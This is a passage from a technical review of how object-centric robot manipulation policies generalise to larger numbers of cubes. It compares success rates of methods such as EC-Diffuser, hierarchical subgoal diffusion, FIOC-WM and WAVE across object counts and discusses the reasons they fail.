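Changing the appearance of objects can reduce success as much as changing their number. The version of the 2024 agent trained on red, green and blue cubes succeeded 92 per cent of the time, but only 38 per cent with three cubes in colours new to the policy. The six-colour version had a similar success rate, 40 per cent, with twice as many cubes as in training. When the colours were also new to the vision model, success was 55 per cent. The vision model tends to turn an unknown colour into the nearest known one, such as brown into green. This causes problems when two cubes turn into the same colour, or when shading makes one cube look different in the goal image. Success may therefore depend more on the combination of colours than on how familiar each one is.

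Star-shaped blocks, which slide much like cubes, barely affected the agent's success rate, which was 90 per cent. Blocks twice as long and twice as wide reduced it to 3 per cent. None of these tests changes the number of objects, so a good score on them is little evidence of how the agent would perform with a fourth cube.

### Imitating instead of exploring

EC-Diffuser uses the same kind of particles but learns from demonstrations, with no reward. Qi and colleagues recorded 2,000 demonstrations for each task, using an agent of the 2024 design that had access to the true positions. Imitation is harder with several objects because n cubes can go to their goals in n! orders. If half the demonstrations start with the red cube and half with the blue one, a network that predicts the average action steers between the two cubes. When Qi and colleagues trained the 2024 transformer to copy actions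 directly, it succeeded with three cubes only 14 per cent of the time.

They replaced it with a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a plausible plan is left. Different starting numbers can lead to different plans, so the model can commit to one order. It generates the next few actions together with the future positions and appearance of the particles. The robot carries out the first action, then the model plans again. The robot never uses the particle predictions, but when the model did not make them, success with three cubes fell from 89 to 53 per cent.

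For the count test, Qi and colleagues trained a larger version on three cubes with colours drawn from six:

| Cubes | Whole-task success | Cubes at their goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| 3 (training) | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 76.7% |
| 6 | 24.0% | 71.1% |

The paper reports the right-hand column in its main text and whole-task success in an appendix. If the cubes had been misplaced independently of one another, only 13 per cent of the six-cube episodes would have been complete, so the misplaced cubes were again concentrated in particular episodes.

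EC-Diffuser therefore matches the 2024 agent at the training count but does worse with four or more cubes. The two tests used different training data and numbers of episodes, but their results do not suggest that imitation improved generalisation across object counts. Qi and colleagues also tested the robot on turning T-shaped blocks to a given angle. After training on three blocks, the average error rose from 0.82 radians with three to about 0.95 with four, compared with 1.57 for random behaviour. The fourth block added no new goal, because the test ignores position and at least two blocks always shared a colour and a target angle.

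The model was also trained on recordings of a real robot moving blocks on a table. It predicted plausible future particles, but it did not control a robot.

### Subgoals that move one cube

More cubes also make a task longer, which is a problem for any method that relies on learned values. The further away the goal is, the more easily errors in those values hide the small gain from one good step. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the agent nearer goals.

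Their system has two parts that learn separately from the same recordings. One is an agent with a value function, built on the transformer of 2024. The other is a diffusion model that takes the current scene and the final goal and generates scenes the robot might reach within 50 steps. At test time, the cube-moving system repeats the following procedure:

1. Generate 256 candidate scenes.
2. Discard those that the value function rates as too far away to reach.
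3. Keep the one closest to the final goal, or use the final goal itself if the candidate is no closer to it than the current scene.
4. Let the agent pursue it for 25 steps.

With true positions as input and three cubes on the table, the chosen type of model produced subgoals that changed the positions of 1.36 cubes on average. A network trained to output a single best subgoal changed 2.96, because it blended several possible futures into one. A subgoal that moves only one cube is easier to reach, regardless of what else is on the table.

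The training data were 3 million steps of a scripted arm that picked up, placed and pushed three cubes more or less at random. The reward indicated only whether the agent had reached the whole goal. In the tests, the episode didn't end when the cubes first reached their places, so they had to stay there. This problem is harder than the 2024 one, and the scores are lower. From images, the full system succeeded in 64.3 per cent of episodes with three cubes and 9.5 per cent with six. Without subgoals, the same agent succeeded in 25.0 and 1.5 per cent. Subgoals helped at every count above one, and with them the success rate fell by a factor of about 7 between three and six cubes, instead of about 17.

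EC-Diffuser, trained on the same recordings, scored 0.3 per cent with three cubes. It scored 83 per cent in its own paper, where it was trained on demonstrations by a skilled agent that was trying to reach a goal. A pixel policy's performance with the number of objects it was trained on can evidently depend at least as much on the data as on how the policy represents objects.

The time limit grew from 1,000 steps for three cubes to 2,000 for six, which kept the time per cube about the same, so a shortage of time cannot explain the decline. Another test used up to seven flat blocks in Tetris-like shapes, which the agent had to push to the right position and angle. After training on three blocks, it covered 61 per cent of the goal areas with three, 32 per cent with six and 21 per cent with seven. Haramati and colleagues report coverage here because few episodes met their standard for full success,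 which was more than 85 per cent coverage for every block. All their stacking tests used true positions, so those results don't show whether the method can stack from images.

The paper also compares object-centric agents with agents that receive the scene as a single vector. The gap depends heavily on the input:

| Agent, three cubes | True positions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Object-centric, with subgoals | 82.5% | 64.3% |
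| Object-centric, no subgoals | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Single vector, with subgoals | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| Single vector, no subgoals | 34.3% | 0.0% |

With true positions, a single-vector agent learned the task about as well as the plain object-centric one, provided it had subgoals. With images, neither single-vector agent completed any episodes. Splitting the scene into objects seems useful for learning from positions and close to essential for learning from images, at least with this amount of data. The single-vector agents were not tested with other numbers of objects.

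### Errors of perception and errors of the policy

A failure with six cubes could mean that the vision model lost track of a cube, or that the policy didn't know what to do with six. Running the same method on true positions helps to separate the two. The 2026 paper does this at every count:

| Cubes | Images | True positions | Images as a share of true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 97.0% | 0.97 |
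| 2 | 77.0% | 94.0% | 0.82 |
| 3 (training) | 64.3% | 82.5% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 65.3% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 19.3% | 49.0% | 0.39 |
| 6 | 9.5% | 25.7% | 0.37 |

When the number of cubes rises from three to six, the success rate falls by a factor of 3.2 with perfect information about the cubes and by a factor of 6.8 with images. The policy therefore accounts for most of the decline, and even with a flawless vision model, the robot would still fail three times out of four with six cubes.

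Some of this would happen even if the vision model were equally reliable at every number of cubes, because each extra cube is another chance for an error. If using images reduced success by the same proportion per cube with six cubes as with three, the share in the last column would be 0.78², or 0.61, and success with six cubes would be about 16 per cent. It was 9.5 per cent, so the proportional reduction per cube was larger with six.

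One likely reason is that this vision model learned from the same recordings as the policy, which show only three cubes. The vision model used in 2024 had seen six. Haramati and colleagues raised the number of particles per camera from 20 to 30 for the six-cube test, so a shortage of particles is probably not the main problem.

Crowding also makes it harder to act from images. The 2024 paper gives some evidence for this, comparing images with true positions at the training count of three cubes. With goals scattered over the table, the agents succeeded 92 per cent of the time from images and 98 per cent from true positions. With the three goals side by side, the figures were 71 and 96 per cent. The gap grew from 6 points to 25, although the number of cubes and the policies were the same. Neighbouring cubes hide one another, and a small error in position can be enough to knock one out of place.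 A test with more cubes on the same table therefore partly measures how well the vision model copes with crowding.

The number of cameras matters for the same reason. When Qi and colleagues removed the side view, success fell from 92 to 75 per cent with two cubes and from 89 to 69 per cent with three. With both views, EC-Diffuser did almost as well from particles as from true positions, which gave 96 per cent with two cubes and 92 per cent with three. One of the true-position figures for two cubes must be slightly wrong, because the paper lists a smaller share of cubes placed than of episodes completed. So perception is nearly solved in these simulators when the number of cubes is the same as in training, there are two cameras, the goals are scattered and the vision model has seen enough cubes.

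The image agent and the true-position agent are separately trained networks, so the performance gap between them includes the extra difficulty of learning from particles as well as the particles' errors at test time. Training a policy on true positions and then giving it positions estimated from images would be a sharper test.

### Learning which objects interact

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Lippe and Magliacane, 2025) uses slot attention to group image features rather than raw pixels. A large vision network, trained beforehand on other images, produces these features, which already carry some meaning. The system then splits each slot into a constant part, such as colour and shape, and a changing part, such as position and velocity.

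Its world model predicts the changing part of each object i from two learned functions:

next state of i = own motion of i + sum of the effects on i of the objects now touching or otherwise affecting it

The model uses the same two functions for all objects, so it can take any number of them. At every step, it infers which pairs of objects are interacting and sums only over those interactions. An added cube on the far side of the table should therefore contribute nothing to the sum. The theory of graph networks is most favourable to generalising to larger scenes when added objects have no effect of this kind.

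The high-level part of the policy chooses which interaction to bring about next, and the low-level part carries it out. For example, the high-level part might choose an interaction between the gripper and the kettle, then one between the kettle and the stove. The number of possible combinations of interactions grows exponentially with the number of objects, so the high-level part considers only one or two objects at a time.

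This is FIOC-WM, the system whose count test went from three objects to eight. Its main results table has one success rate for each kind of generalisation, not one for each count, so it doesn't show where performance starts to fall. There is a breakdown by count for the world model, in a simple two-dimensional world of coloured shapes. It measures how far the inferred interactions differ from the true ones, with zero for a perfect match:

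| Test | Error by number of objects |
|---|---|
| Same kind of scene as in training | 0.09 with 3, 0.12 with 5, 0.16 with 7, 0.27 with 9 |
| New compositions of objects | 0.12 with 4, 0.19 with 6, 0.23 with 8, 0.32 with 10 |
| New compositions, interactions read from attention weights | 0.15 with 4, 0.29 with 6, 0.35 with 8, 0.48 with 10 |

The errors nearly triple from four objects to ten, but they also triple from three to nine when nothing about the scene is new. Most of the increase therefore comes from the size of the scene rather than its unfamiliarity. The last row supports modelling interactions explicitly, since attention weights poorly indicate which objects affect each other, increasingly so in larger scenes. When Feng and colleagues removed the interaction model in a set of household tasks and let every object affect every other, success on new compositions fell from 70 to 52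 per cent.

Their other tests cover only new colours, shapes and sequences of skills, and the object-centric systems don't always score highest on them. When the objects in the pushing and switching task had new attributes, TD-MPC2, a world model that doesn't divide the scene into objects, scored 0.95 and Feng and colleagues' method scored 0.91, although they write that their method wins on all the generalisation tasks. Their method did lead in the household simulators with more varied objects, by 0.79 to 0.65 and by 0.76 to 0.69. A model that doesn't divide the image into objects can evidently handle new colours on a simple task, but these scores don't show whether it could also handle more objects.

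## Policies that act on one selected object at a time

Most of the robot agents described so far take in every object at once, so their input changes with each added object. Markers avoid this, but the 2002 marker agents had to find the right block by moving their focus, and they often lost it. Later methods also describe the scene around one chosen object or place, but they don't need to search for it because the program that chooses it has access to the whole scene.

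### Scoring every place before moving

*Deictic Image Mapping* (Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri, 2018) represents each possible robot motion by an image of the place where it would end. The robot takes an image of the table from above, and a motion planner can move its hand to any reachable position and angle. For each candidate position and angle, the program crops the image around the hand's destination and rotates the crop to match the hand's angle. A network estimates the value of opening or closing the gripper there, and the robot carries out the action with the highest estimate.

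In the simplest task, the agent must put one of two disks beside the other on a grid. A good place for the disk is an empty square next to the other disk, and the cut-out looks the same wherever that square is on the grid. A network that received the whole grid needed more training as the grid grew from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5. On the largest grid, the network that received cut-outs learned much faster.

The agent compares all the cut-outs before it moves, so it cannot lose its focus, whereas a marker agent uses an action for every look. The drawback is that there are many candidates to compare: a task with two blocks had 26,912 possible actions (841 positions, 16 angles and a choice between picking and placing). Extra blocks do not increase this number because it depends on the size of the table and how fine the grid is.

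Each estimate still uses only one cut-out, the state of the gripper and the cut-outs for the last few actions. Platt and colleagues prove that the agent loses nothing by this if the next state of the gripper depends only on what is in the cut-out and the reward can be computed from the same limited information. They note that the encoding suits tasks in which the result of an action depends only on the local geometry. Picking up a free-standing block is such a task. The condition on rewards is harder to meet with many objects, because a reward for putting thirty cubes in place depends on much more of the table than a few cut-outs can show.

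The method worked on a real arm after training in simulation. The robot stacked three cubes in 90 per cent of 50 trials and four cubes in 84 per cent, but Platt and colleagues trained it separately for each task, so these results do not test generalisation across object counts. In another task, they dropped eight rectangular blocks on the table and removed one after each successful stack of two. The number of blocks changed during the test, but the single success rate, 80 per cent of 83 attempts, does not show whether the change affected performance.

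### Choosing the anchor by hand

In October 2026, Derstroff and colleagues tested relative coordinates, which also require selecting one object, the anchor, but keep every object in the input. Over 13 Atari games, relative coordinates raised their transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 1 is human performance.

The benefit depends on choosing the right anchor. In Tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a randomly moving distractor, neither better than the 1.8 it made with absolute coordinates. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchor for each game by hand and kept it the same throughout.

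Their tests vary the number of objects in Tag by adding or removing distractors and landmarks, but there is always one player and one target. If thirty cubes each have a goal, the most relevant cube changes as the agent works, so the agent has to choose repeatedly.

### A skill for one cube

WAVE (Warping Actions and Views of an Expert), which Mattes and colleagues introduced in November 2026, learns which object to act on. It starts from a skill, a policy that has learned to move a single cube to its goal in an otherwise empty scene. The skill succeeds in 97 per cent of such episodes, and its weights then stay frozen. Two new policies learn to use the skill with many cubes. The selection policy chooses the cube to work on, and the warping policy adjusts the skill's inputs and commands so that the robot takes the other cubes into account.

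The skill receives 65 numbers describing the robot, the selected cube and its goal, and nothing about the other cubes. Like a propositional representation, this is a fixed-length list, but its cube entries describe whichever cube is selected instead of a particular cube such as block1 or block2. The list is therefore the same length for thirty cubes as for one.

The selection policy gives each cube that is not yet at its goal a score:

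score = β tanh(f) − α(d + ℓ/p) + θ

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube, and ℓ is the distance from the cube to its goal plus a small constant. A network estimates p, the chance that an attempt to place the cube will succeed. A cube needs 1/p attempts on average, so the bracket is roughly the total travel needed to place it. The network also outputs the priority f, which can change the order of cubes that need similar amounts of travel but cannot outweigh a large difference in travel. The bonus θ applies only to the cube already selected, which discourages the robot from abandoning it.

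For example, suppose cube A is 0.5 metres from the gripper, cube B is 0.2 metres away, and ℓ is 1 metre for both. Before training, p is close to 1 for both, so the costs are about 1.5 for A and 1.2 for B, and the robot chooses B. But if B belongs on top of a cube that is not there yet, attempts to place it will fail. Once p has fallen to 0.4 for B and settled at 0.9 for A, the costs are about 1.6 for A and 2.7 for B, and the robot chooses A. The policy can therefore learn from failed attempts which cube to place first.

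### Adjusting the skill's inputs and commands

Left to itself, the skill would run into cubes that it does not know about. It would also never let go of a cube, because it learned only to bring one to its goal and hold it there. The warping policy corrects this at every control step, 20 times a second. For each number that it can adjust, it chooses a multiplier m and an offset o:

new value = m × old value + o

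An input or command is unchanged when its multiplier m is 1 and its offset o is 0. If a stack stands between the cube and its goal, the policy can add an offset to the goal's sideways coordinate so that the skill moves toward a point beside the stack, then remove the offset once the path is clear. To release a cube, the policy can set the grip command's multiplier to zero and use the offset to open the gripper. The policy can adjust 47 inputs and eight commands, although the gantry robot in the main experiments leaves four of these 55 unused.

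The warping policy needs information about the surroundings to choose the corrections. For each of the other cubes, a small network computes a fixed number of scores from the cube's position relative to the selected cube, the goal and the robot, and from whether it is already in place. WAVE then pools the scores by keeping the lowest value of each across all these cubes.

Both policies learn from the same reward. At every step, the agent receives a small reward proportional to the share of cubes in place. It also receives a bonus the first time each cube reaches its goal and a larger bonus for finishing. At the start of training, the warping policy leaves each setting unchanged with a probability of 80 per cent, so the robot explores by making small changes to a skill that already works.

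In WAVE, the selected cube determines which object a short description is about, much like the focus in the MIT experiments, though Mattes and colleagues do not compare WAVE with markers. Unlike the MIT agents, WAVE's selection policy receives information about every unplaced cube and chooses one directly. It chooses again only when a cube reaches its goal or a placed cube comes off its goal. Because WAVE has the full state available, it avoids most of the hidden-state problem that the MIT agents faced, but it does not solve that problem.

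The warping policy's input can still lack relevant information. For example, two cubes with different friction may need different corrections even though the input is the same for both.

### From at most nine cubes to thirty

The main experiments use a simulated gantry, which carries a gripper along three straight axes. The cubes have 16-centimetre edges, and a stacked cube can be up to 8.5 centimetres off its goal horizontally and still count as placed. Mattes and colleagues trained a separate pair of policies for each task, with a random number of cubes in each episode. They then tested the frozen policies with up to thirty:

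| Task | Most cubes in training | Success with 10 | Success with 20 | Success with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 6 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Square | 9 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Stacks of three | 7 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Wall | 8 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Pyramid | 6 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Stacks of six | 7 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

These are whole-task success rates, averaged over three training runs with 20 episodes each. The policies generalise well beyond the six objects that earlier learned manipulation policies reached in the same paper's survey, though the tasks and robots differ. The exact figures are uncertain, because when Mattes and colleagues ran the same policies on 64 episodes per training run, success with twenty cubes in stacks of three was 0.81 instead of 0.95. The lower figure is probably the better estimate, since it comes from about three times as many episodes.

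Generalisation is best on the tasks where cubes depend least on one another. Each cube in a line stands on the floor, and its place does not depend on the other cubes. In a pyramid, most cubes need two others beneath them, so one knock can undo several placements. The line task also had an advantage in the test, because the researchers widened its workspace to fit thirty cubes. The other tasks stayed in the original area, which became more crowded with each extra cube.

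The tall stacks show that the policies can go beyond the structures they built in training. Training used at most seven cubes, so no episode involved placing anything on a second stack. The robot still built the second stack up to five cubes high, and success was at least 0.97 with up to eleven cubes. Success fell to 0.85 with twelve, which required placing a sixth cube on the second stack. From 24 cubes on, the robot never finished, mainly because stacks fell over.

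Because an episode ends as soon as every cube is in position, the success rates include some structures that would not have lasted. In a stricter test, a scripted routine opened the gripper and lifted it away, and the researchers checked the cubes two seconds later. For stacks of three, success fell from 0.81 to 0.73 with twenty cubes and from 0.45 to 0.38 with thirty. For stacks of six, it fell from 0.86 to 0.41 with fifteen cubes. The routine caused part of the loss, as it displaced the cube in about a tenth of episodes even with only one cube present.

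### Two steps forward, one step back

With thirty cubes, the robot spends much of its time repairing damage. In stacks of three, cubes came off their goals 7.5 times per episode with ten cubes and 126 times with thirty. Mattes and colleagues analyse this by dividing each episode into attempts. An attempt lasts as long as the same cube stays selected, which is about 2.3 seconds on average. It places its cube with probability p and knocks an average of λ other cubes off their goals, so the net progress per attempt is

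ρ = p − λ

If every attempt gains at least ρ cubes on average, whatever has happened before, then placing N cubes takes at most N/ρ attempts on average. The table applies this bound to stacks of three, using the measured averages. The last column is the number of attempts that fit into the limit of 20 seconds per cube.

| Cubes | p | λ | ρ | N/ρ | Attempts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 5 | 26 |
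| 7 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 13 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 27 | 87 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 100 | 174 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 273 | 261 |

With thirty cubes, the bound on the average number of attempts is slightly more than the time limit allows, which is consistent with the robot finishing 41 per cent of these episodes.

The chance of placing the selected cube hardly changes between three cubes and thirty, so this part of the behaviour generalises very well. However, the robot knocks off more of the other cubes per attempt. Some increase is unavoidable because there are more cubes to hit, and the number knocked off per attempt falls from 0.057 to 0.021 when divided by the number of cubes in the scene. But the robot places at most one cube per attempt, so it makes little net progress if it knocks off nearly as many as it places.

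On the pyramid, net progress was 0.25 with ten cubes, −0.01 with twenty and −0.03 with thirty. The bound does not apply to a negative value. In the episodes used for these measurements, success fell from 0.93 with ten cubes to 0.19 with twenty and 0.01 with thirty. (This policy had trained on up to ten cubes.)

The measured averages do not show that the theorem's condition holds. An attempt near the end of an episode probably makes less progress than an earlier one, because it can disturb more finished cubes. The test with 60 seconds per cube supports this. With thirty cubes, that would allow about 780 attempts, nearly three times the 273 in the table, yet success rose only to 0.67.

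Mattes and colleagues also bound the chance that the robot needs more than cN attempts, where c is the number of attempts allowed per cube:

exp( −2(ρc − 1)²N / (c(1 + λ_max)²) )

Here λ_max is the largest number of cubes that one attempt can knock off. For seven cubes, with eight attempts per cube and a λ_max of 4, the bound is 0.50, but only 2 per cent of episodes failed. For thirty cubes, the formula requires c to be above 9.1, but the normal time limit allows only about 8.7. The average progress per attempt is therefore more informative than this bound.

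### How much the selection policy contributes

To find out whether the robot needs to learn which cube to choose, the researchers trained new warping policies with two scripted rules. One picks a cube at random and the other picks the cube nearest to the gripper. Both consider only cubes whose goals the robot can currently fill, so they never try to place a cube on a missing support. The learned policy does not have this help. The table gives average success over object counts beyond the training range:

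| Selection | Stacks of three | Square | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Nearest first | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With random selection, the robot completed no episode with five or more cubes in the stacks and pyramid tasks, or with nine or more in the square task. One possible explanation is that the robot abandons cubes while moving them. If it knocks a finished cube off its goal while carrying another, a new random choice will usually send it to a different cube, whereas the nearest-first rule will normally choose the one in its gripper. Impossible orders cannot explain the failures, because the nearest-first rule relies on the same filter.

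The nearest-first rule beat the learned policy on the square, scoring 0.95 against 0.55 at thirty cubes. A sensible order is therefore essential, but on simple structures the designer can specify it in one line of code. Learning helped on the pyramid, where filling the nearest available place can make later places harder to reach.

The corrections to the skill are harder to replace. When the warping policy could change only the skill's inputs, average success on the stacks was 0.81, almost the same as for the full method, but success on the pyramid was 0.07. When it could change only the commands, success was 0.22 on the stacks and 0.15 on the pyramid. Changing the inputs lets the skill plan a different movement, while changing the commands can only alter a movement already heading the wrong way. Building a pyramid requires both kinds of change, probably because the robot has to release each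 cube without disturbing its supports.

### Minimum, mean and attention

Mattes and colleagues tested whether WAVE's generalisation depends on the minimum by training versions with a mean and with an attention-weighted mean in its place:

| Pooling over the other cubes | Stacks, average beyond training | Stacks, 30 cubes | Pyramid, average beyond training | Pyramid, 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
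| Minimum | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Minimum pooling was clearly best for the stacks and attention for the pyramid, even though softmax weights spread out as objects are added. The choice of pooling matters, but no single choice explains why WAVE generalises. All three versions keep the selected cube separate from the pooled description of its neighbours, so the robot has exact information about the cube it is moving even when that description is poor.

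The experiment does not include a network that passes information between the other cubes, so it cannot show whether selecting one cube works better than using the transformers and graph networks that process all cubes together.

### Baselines that did not learn the task

Mattes and colleagues trained the ten baselines to provide that comparison, using the line and stacks of three, with the same number of cubes and simulation steps as WAVE. Nine of the ten failed within the training range, so their results with six cubes, where they completed at most 2 per cent of episodes, provide no evidence about extrapolation. One of the nine was the transformer that Haramati and colleagues introduced in 2024. It succeeded with a single cube in 53 per cent of stacking episodes and 20 per cent of line episodes, and never with two. In its original paper, the same design pushed three cubes to their goals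 in 84 per cent of episodes, so the failure may have more to do with the new task and the training budget than with the architecture.

With a scripted choice of cube, the frozen skill alone succeeded on the stacks in 97 per cent of episodes with one cube, 17 per cent with two and none with three. Choosing one cube at a time is not enough if the policy that moves it ignores the others.

Ignoring other objects does less harm when the robot only has to pick one up. In *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), a robot hand learned from human demonstrations with a single object on the table. It then picked a designated target from four objects in 80.0 per cent of trials, compared with 81.7 per cent when the target was alone. The objects started in four separate positions, and the robot did not have to build anything next to them.

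The only baseline that learned the training range was a version of WAVE that set its corrections to the skill's inputs once, at the start of each episode. On the stacks, it succeeded in 60 per cent of episodes with ten cubes and 8 per cent with twenty, against 98 and 95 per cent for the full method. This is good evidence that the robot has to keep adjusting to the cubes around it. But the baseline also works on one selected cube, so the comparison does not show how a policy that processes all the cubes together would have done after learning the same task.

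### A bulkier robot

The results were much weaker on a simulated Franka Panda, a jointed research arm, with 4-centimetre cubes. The researchers trained one skill for a gripper and another for a rounded tip that can only push:

| Cubes | Gripper, stacks of three | Gripper, pyramid | Pusher, line | Pusher, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
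| 9 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Training included up to seven cubes for the stacks, six for the pyramid and nine for the two pushing tasks. With the gripper, success fell well before the number of cubes exceeded the training range. Mattes and colleagues think this is probably because the arm's large body hits neighbouring cubes. The pusher did better on the line, where it still succeeded in 62 per cent of episodes with twenty cubes. On the square, it had to push the last cubes in across others already in place.

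The same method scaled to thirty cubes on one robot but struggled with six on another. The skill received information about one cube in both cases, so a fixed-size description is not sufficient. The robot also needs room to act on one object without moving the rest.

The researchers tested one stacking policy on a real Panda arm. It had to build a tower of three and a tower of two from five cubes, with the two bottom cubes already in place. All five cubes reached their goals in eight of ten runs. In five of those eight, the robot also let go of the last cube and left both towers standing. In simulation, episodes ended before the last release, so the policy had never learned that it had to let go. These runs show that the policy can work on a physical robot, but they don't test whether it generalises to new object counts, because five cubes is within the training range.

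### Tasks that need more than a goal for each cube

In all these experiments, the robot received the position of every cube, either from the simulator or, on the real arm, from four cameras that tracked printed tags on the cubes. Hidden tags and small tracking errors still disturbed the policy. Nobody has yet tested WAVE with a vision model that has to find objects without tags.

Every object also needs a goal position, which the selection policy uses to identify the cubes that still need work. In the green-block task, the agent had to decide to move a red block that had no goal of its own. WAVE does not make that decision, because it would never select such a block unless the designer first gave it a goal. Objects that should stay put are easier to include, since their starting positions can be their goals. When half the cubes in the line and square tasks had such goals, success with twenty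 cubes was 0.98 after further training on up to ten. However, the robot still disturbed those cubes, and cubes came off their goals and went back about 33 times per episode.

Taking a structure apart is also difficult. Mattes and colleagues started some episodes with a finished pyramid and asked the robot to turn it into a square. With six cubes it usually succeeded, but by knocking the pyramid over and collecting the pieces. When a falling cube counted as failure, the success rate was 0.92 with three cubes, 0.42 with six and 0.10 with ten. The skill was trained to pick up only free-standing cubes, which may be why the robot struggled to lift one block off another. The marker agents had to learn this same move in 2002.
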